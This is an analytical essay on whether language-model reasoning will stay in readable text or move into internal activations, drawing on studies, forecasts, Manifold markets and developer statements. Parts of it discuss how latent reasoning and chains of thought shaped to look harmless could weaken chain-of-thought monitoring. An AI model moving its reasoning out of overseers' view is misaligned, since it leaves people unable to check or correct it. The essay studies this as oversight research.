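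The difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in its number of digits. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used problems without such clues. Each gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. After controlling for text length, the length of a model's chain of thought still correlated with the solving times of 120 people, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.55 depending on the model.

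DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had the lowest of these correlations, but the correlation wasn't reliably lower than DeepSeek-R1's. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be necessary for the effect. The same stories were also difficult for both people and models. People were right 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

Difficulty can also be detected in models that don't write out their reasoning. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* predicted people's response times from a model's uncertainty about which option a person would choose. So a correlation between response times and the length of a model's reasoning chain may show only that the same problems are hard for people and models.

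Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that people and models handle those problems differently. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle. The models made only one attempt per puzzle, and their failed chains were about twice as long as their successful ones. Models still differed clearly from people after accounting for differences between puzzles. People seem to give up early on some problems, while models keep writing without making progress. The pattern was similar on intuitive questions but less clear on a third task.

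People seem better than language models at judging when more thought is worthwhile. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek et al., 2025) found that, across more than 12 million online games, players thought longer in positions where further calculation helped more. The relationship was stronger among better players.

### Tasks where thinking makes things worse

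Deliberation can also hurt people, for example when they try to describe a face in words before recognising it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six such tasks from psychology and gave them to models with and without written reasoning. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from an invented grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
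| Recognising a face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that break a simple rule | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Estimating water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best apartment (clearest cases) | 80% | 87% |

Reasoning in writing hurt performance on the first three tasks, as deliberation does in people. In the labelling task, GPT-4o had to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the right group for eight of them, but each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. When it reasoned in writing, GPT-4o kept looking for a general rule and didn't improve beyond about eight correct answers out of ten. Clearly instructing it to match the licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the problem was the strategy that writing encouraged.

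The other three tasks show where people and models differ. Liu and colleagues point out that people choose apartments badly after deliberating because they can't remember dozens of features, while a model can reread them all. The models have seen a lot of formal logic, unlike the people in the original experiment. People judge tilted cups better by imagining the movement, but the models have no experience of moving anything. So deliberation hurts both people and models when words are a poor tool for the task, but it doesn't hurt models when the cause is a specifically human limit.

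These models are old, but newer ones still sometimes do worse when they think for longer. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on tests of understanding other people's beliefs, wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Harder questions could cause both, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so the length itself seems to do some harm.

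### Where the human comparison breaks down

A forward pass and a quick human judgement may involve a similar number of steps in sequence. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so a judgement that takes half a second has time for only about a hundred steps. Large transformers have dozens of layers. But the brain's connections form loops, and a person who needs more steps can keep thinking silently for minutes. This kind of thought is deliberate but unwritten, so it matches neither a forward pass nor written reasoning.

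A forward pass can also process far more information at once than a person, who can keep only a few things in mind. It can draw on more memorised facts than any person knows.

Human solving times are a misleading description of what happens inside the network. Astra has a half-hour horizon in competition maths, measured against people with paper, but this doesn't mean that it has half an hour's worth of human intuition. Hardly anyone could solve such problems at a glance, yet Astra often fails on chains of facts that take people two minutes.

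Within competition maths, the time a person needs for a problem is a fairly good guide to whether a model has to write out its reasoning, but it is a poor guide across different kinds of task. This suggests that models don't divide their work between internal and written reasoning as people do. In the curves fitted to Astra's results, when a task takes people ten times as long, the odds of an immediate correct answer fall only by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.5. The shortage of hard questions makes these curves look flatter than they should, but Astra's uneven scores on short puzzles also suggest that human time is a poor guide.

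The analogy with human thinking works better for learning than for predicting what a model can do without writing out steps. Training can move work from written steps into the network, somewhat as practice lets people do in their heads what they once did on paper, but the work that moves most easily isn't necessarily what people find easiest. A fairer comparison would give people the same questions with no paper and only a few seconds to answer. If people and models then failed on the same questions, it would be much more plausible that models and people need written steps for the same kinds of work.

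## Forecasts of where the reasoning will happen

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, several forecasters made dated predictions about reasoning without written steps. Some predicted how much a model could work out before writing anything, and others predicted whether developers would build networks that reason at length in their activations. Astra's test results can settle predictions about ability, but they reveal little about its design, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

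### Gao's question about Euler and uranium

Leo Gao opened his January 2023 prediction to betting in *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, a market on Manifold, where people bet on future events, mostly with play money. The model had to be recognisably a transformer, roughly a 2023 model with more data and computing power. Its developer couldn't have trained it specifically on questions that combine unrelated facts, and the prompt couldn't include solved examples of them. Other prompting tricks were allowed. The answer had to be right at temperature 0, meaning that the model always picks its most probable token. The price for "yes" was 49% at one point and 90% after more trading.

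Greenblatt argues in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* that Gao was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the sum right every time even with random sampling, a tougher condition than Gao's. Greenblatt's usual prompts contained solved examples, which Gao's terms exclude. But the older Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also got it right every time when he instead repeated the question five times.

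Gao's harder question, which turns the sum into the name of an element, is a closer call. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without, so the verdict under the same terms depends on whether filler counts as a prompting trick. A commenter on Manifold proposed a stricter standard for sums of this kind. A model that is 99% reliable on the facts and 99% on the arithmetic should get about 98% of the combinations right. The commenter would have accepted 96% but not 70%. The best models scored 86% and 89% on Greenblatt's wider set of such sums, between those two figures.

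*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra can manage four or five hops, which removes most of the doubt about the ability. Gao also wanted to know whether more data and computing power would be enough, and that remains open. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic or Google trained on questions of this type. Another commenter suspected that distilling written chains into a network's layers would break the rules, and developers may well do something like that when they train new models on old models' solutions.

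### Redwood's trend line

Ward and colleagues extrapolated their trend in no-CoT time horizons, fitted to data up to April 2026, to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even the slow end of their interval reached almost 10 minutes by 2030.

Astra arrived about five months after the researchers' data ended. They estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. It passed the forecast for 2028 more than a year early and may already have reached the one for 2030. Even the critic of their method thought the horizon was probably above 8 minutes. At the fastest growth rate in the original interval, a doubling every 167 days, the horizon would have risen from 3 minutes to only 5 or 6 by September. The interval covered uncertainty about the pace of steady growth but did not allow for a jump.

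*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also contains a result that points the other way. Its appendix fits a separate horizon for each benchmark, though only 16 benchmarks gave a usable one. These horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage, and the median was only a few minutes, hardly more than GPT-5.5's overall 3 minutes. But a benchmark on which Astra makes almost no mistakes can't yield a horizon, so this median leaves out many of Astra's best results.

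A new extrapolation depends mostly on how one treats the jump. If the horizon was 25 minutes in September 2026 and then resumes doubling every 373 days, it will be about four hours at the start of 2030. If Astra brought forward progress that would have come anyway, the old forecast of 25 minutes for 2030 could still be right. Testing one more model won't show which case is right unless the suite contains harder tasks.

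### *AI 2027* and the fictional OpenBrain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up the company's research. In the story, OpenBrain adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its newest model in March 2027. The network passes its activations back to its early layers, so it can reason for a long time without writing. Its long-term memory also consists of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text.

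That date is still to come, but The Information's report that Astra uses recurrent depth made some researchers think the scenario was coming true early. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". But if Pachocki is right that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Astra can't reason without text for long stretches as the scenario describes. Hashim calls the reported change a very small but potentially significant step towards neuralese.

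The forecast will be hard to judge wrong even if what it predicts for March 2027 doesn't happen by then. Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 their most likely year for AI as capable as people at nearly everything, though their medians were somewhat later, and they thought events in 2027 could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster. They also listed substitutes for neuralese that would fit their scenario equally well, such as artificial languages that people can't read, or English chains of thought that training has made look harmless. They acknowledged that the first systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make the outcome "importantly different and more optimistic".

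### Does running the layers twice count?

In May 2026, four months before Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. The experts remained divided over whether latent reasoning architectures will take over. The paper also rates the likelihood of various threats to oversight, with "likely" meaning a 55–75% chance, but nobody can score these forecasts yet because their deadline is the full automation of AI research rather than a calendar date.

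In these forecasts, the definition of latent reasoning matters even more than the date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes latent reasoning architectures as ones that let a model reason entirely inside its internal state. Betting questions have used much looser wording. Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?* counts a model as "yes" if, at least once, it processes a vector with the same weights that produced it, with no words in between. Manifold's *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?* gives the designs of Hao and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues (the latter a looped network) as examples that would count.

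| Wording | What it requires | Would a network that runs its layers twice qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Long reasoning in activations, without text | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Reasoning entirely in internal states | No |
| Manifold, latent space | One reuse of the same weights on a vector | Yes |
| Manifold, non-token chains | Activations fed back to earlier layers | Probably |

If The Information's report is right, Astra meets the looser definitions and fails the stricter ones. In another Manifold market, on when the best language model will reason in latent space, 16 traders at one point gave a 39% chance by January 2027, 57% by 2028 and 65% by 2029. Such odds are hard to interpret because some traders may have had a modest loop in mind and others something like neuralese.

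### Why reasoning might stay in text

A standard transformer can train on every token of a known text at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of the sentence "This is an example", where the network can learn to predict "is", "an" and "example" simultaneously because each prediction needs only the words before it. If each pass also needed a vector from the previous pass, the network would have to finish processing "This" before it could start on "is". Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that this was why no leading company had adopted a design that passes vectors this way by April 2025. Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, sees a general trade-off between parallel training and passes that can do more, and notes that parallel training had mattered more so far.

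This argument has held up well as a case against feeding activations from token to token, but it is much weaker against loops. A looped network repeats its layers at each token, so it can still process all the tokens of a text in parallel. We would therefore expect companies to try loops before neuralese, and The Information's report suggests that OpenAI did.

The disadvantage of losing parallel training may also be shrinking. In reinforcement learning the model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway, so recurrence slows that stage less than it slows pretraining. *AI 2027* forecast that by April 2027 the trade-off would look much better for neuralese, partly because training after pretraining would make up a larger share of the total. If Ord is right that xAI spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining by July 2025, that shift came quickly, at least at xAI. There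 is still no public sign that a leading company has responded by adopting neuralese.

Text also has an advantage from pretraining, which shows a model huge numbers of explanations and worked solutions, so reinforcement learning can begin with a model that already reasons passably in words. There is no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. The small experiments support this argument. Coconut did worse than a model with no latent steps unless its training started from written solutions. Geiping and colleagues' looped model could start its work on each token from the previous token's final state without special training, but Arike found no sign that this improved its results.

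In a comment on Arike's post, nostalgebraist argued that people use a better network for harder problems. GPT-4 could presumably solve in a single pass some problems that GPT-3.5 could solve only in writing, but users gave it harder problems that again needed written steps, rather than having it write less. Reasoning in activations and reasoning in text might therefore be complements, so that a network that can do more per pass also gains more from writing.

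The record up to 2025 fits this argument closely. Epoch AI found that the amount of text needed for a fixed score on FrontierMath fell sharply, while the models with the highest scores could still write longer and longer chains. Astra is harder to reconcile with the argument because it writes less than its predecessor. But the argument concerns the hardest tasks each model can do, so a shorter chain on the same task doesn't contradict it. Astra also still fails most sudoku puzzles when it can't write, so it still has uses for text.

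Nostalgebraist also pointed out that a loop has to keep all its intermediate results in a vector of fixed size. Suppose a problem requires calculating 10,000 subtotals and then finding the middle one. A model that only loops would eventually run out of room in the vector, while a model that writes can put each subtotal in the text, where later passes can look it up along with the activations stored there. Nostalgebraist called part of this argument "hand-wavey", and the argument doesn't apply to a network that loops a few times per token and also writes.

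Even if nostalgebraist is right, monitoring could become much less effective, because a model might write as much as ever on the hardest problems while doing more unseen reasoning between words. Among models of about equal ability, Arike would therefore prefer the one that can do the least reasoning in a single forward pass.

### Why it might move into activations

The best-known argument for reasoning in activations is about bandwidth. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the numbers inside the network. The vector that passes between layers holds thousands of these numbers. With 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it could carry 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much as a token. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare a model that has to write down its reasoning with a person who has short-term memory loss and must constantly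 take notes.

That comparison exaggerates the handicap, because later passes can still use the activations stored at earlier tokens. The experiments also haven't shown an advantage close to a thousandfold. Coconut improved results on grade-school maths less than written reasoning did, though such a small network may not have learned to use the extra capacity during training.

Cost is a better argument for loops. Hashim explains that they can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. The saving is mainly in parameters, since a second run through the layers takes about as much computation as the first. If a developer runs all of an existing design's layers twice, each token costs roughly twice as much, so the change is worthwhile only if answers become less than half as long or noticeably better. Studies of looped networks have found modest savings in training, and for one open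 model a third run wasn't worth the cost. Economics therefore favours a little looping at present, which would leave most long reasoning in text.

The best-supported argument that more reasoning will happen inside the network doesn't depend on new architectures. Better pretraining lets a network do more in each pass, so models write less on problems of a given difficulty. This fits a remark by Pachocki, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, that monitoring is getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The growth in no-CoT horizons since 2019 supports him, because most of it came from ordinary transformers, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Shorter chains of thought are weaker evidence, because they may just contain fewer mistakes.

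### What developers say they will do

OpenAI has been the most explicit about wanting to keep reasoning readable, which it calls "a core goal of the research program" in Astra's system card. In September 2026 Pachocki called monitoring the chain of thought the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says the company hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect it from such pressure. This is getting harder, because models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

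None of these statements commits OpenAI to a maximum depth or rules out recurrence. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses it, and that OpenAI referred further questions back to Pachocki's post. Some safety researchers want companies to go further and refuse to give up any readable reasoning for better performance.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which urged developers to study how to preserve readable reasoning. Their signatures show that people inside these companies take the problem seriously, but don't commit the companies to anything. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked each developer to publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning, including how it would weigh performance against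 monitorability. It also asked for rough figures on the computing power and number of researchers each company devotes to such designs. Those figures would help a forecaster more than a general statement of intent, because a company spending heavily on recurrence probably hopes to use it.

### Wording a forecast question

A useful forecasting question has to specify the model, the tasks, the reasoning budget and the threshold. "The state-of-the-art model" is a poor choice because the lead can change within days. Reece mentions that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out in the same week as Astra. Redwood Research suggests covering all "near-frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models inside a company that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The definition includes research prototypes, where a new design would appear first.

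The budget has to cover more than reasoning tokens. Filler made the difference between 20% and 80% on Gao's harder question, and solved examples can matter as much. For a question about ability, one could write:

> By the end of 2028, will a publicly available model correctly answer at least half of 300 newly written eight-hop questions? The model must be able to recall each individual fact involved. It gets one attempt per question, may be given ten solved examples and 300 filler tokens, and must write nothing before the answer.

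Eight hops are well beyond what Astra can reliably do with recalled facts, so the answer isn't already known. Counting hops also avoids estimating how long people take. Anyone who prefers a time horizon should fix the tasks and the curve-fitting method in advance, and preferably ask about 80% success rather than 50%.

A question about architecture needs a measure that doesn't depend on words such as "latent". Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is no help here, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research proposes reporting opaque serial depth as a multiple of the depth of some open model, with the same method for both:

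> By the end of 2028, will an outside evaluator report that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has a near-frontier model with more than ten times the opaque serial depth of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3?

The threshold would be about 117,000 by Google DeepMind's method. An ordinary transformer that runs its layers twice would fall far short, while a model that takes a hundred latent steps between words would probably pass. The question should be void if no company allows an outside check, because people would otherwise be betting on disclosure as much as on design.

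Neither question tests whether reasoning in activations has become the better method. Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* required an open model with illegible reasoning to beat the best open models with legible reasoning on two standard benchmarks. A similar condition would help in questions about frontier models, though a model could still win because of better training data rather than illegible reasoning.

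To forecast how models will divide their reasoning between activations and text, one could take problems that the best model solves about half the time with 30,000 reasoning tokens and measure what share it solves with none. If the 2026 problems are kept, the share will almost certainly rise as networks improve. If they are replaced every year with problems that are just as hard for the newest model, nostalgebraist's argument implies that the share will stay low. Someone who expects activations to replace written reasoning should predict that it will rise on the new problems too.
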